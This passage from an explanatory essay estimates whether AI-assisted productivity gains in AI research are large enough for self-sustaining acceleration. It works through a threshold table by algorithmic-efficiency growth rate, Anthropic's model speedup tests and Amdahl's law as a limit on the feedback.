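which is about 9% per point. This is well below 15%, although Cunningham and colleagues regard the fourfold figure as very likely too high. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

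The estimate also counts a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that the true effect on research is smaller, because labour is only one input. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the fourfold gain per person raises research effort by only about 5% per point.

Feedback below the threshold can still amplify an improvement. With b at 0.087, the product is about 0.56. An outside improvement that raised algorithmic efficiency by 1% would eventually lead to another 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. With b at 0.05, the total is about 1.5%.

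The threshold is uncertain, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how fast their algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, and the table shows the threshold for each, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
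| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest of these rates, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 5% would not. The tenfold estimate is relevant here because it covers improvements to all stages of development, not just the main training phase. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback is currently too weak therefore depends a good deal on using the threefold figure.

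It also depends on averaging over 16 points, when the gain per point has probably been rising. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first 10 points and to four times that level over the last 6, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last 6 would be about 16% each, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Asking the same researchers about each new model as they start using it would help more than another estimate of the average.

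Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of progress, because AI is much better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against expecting the same gains in real training, where engineers have already removed much of the waste. If a company's chips already run at half of their maximum efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double that efficiency.

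Amdahl's law applies to compute as well as to time. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. After that, the pace of progress depends on whoever is working on the other process.
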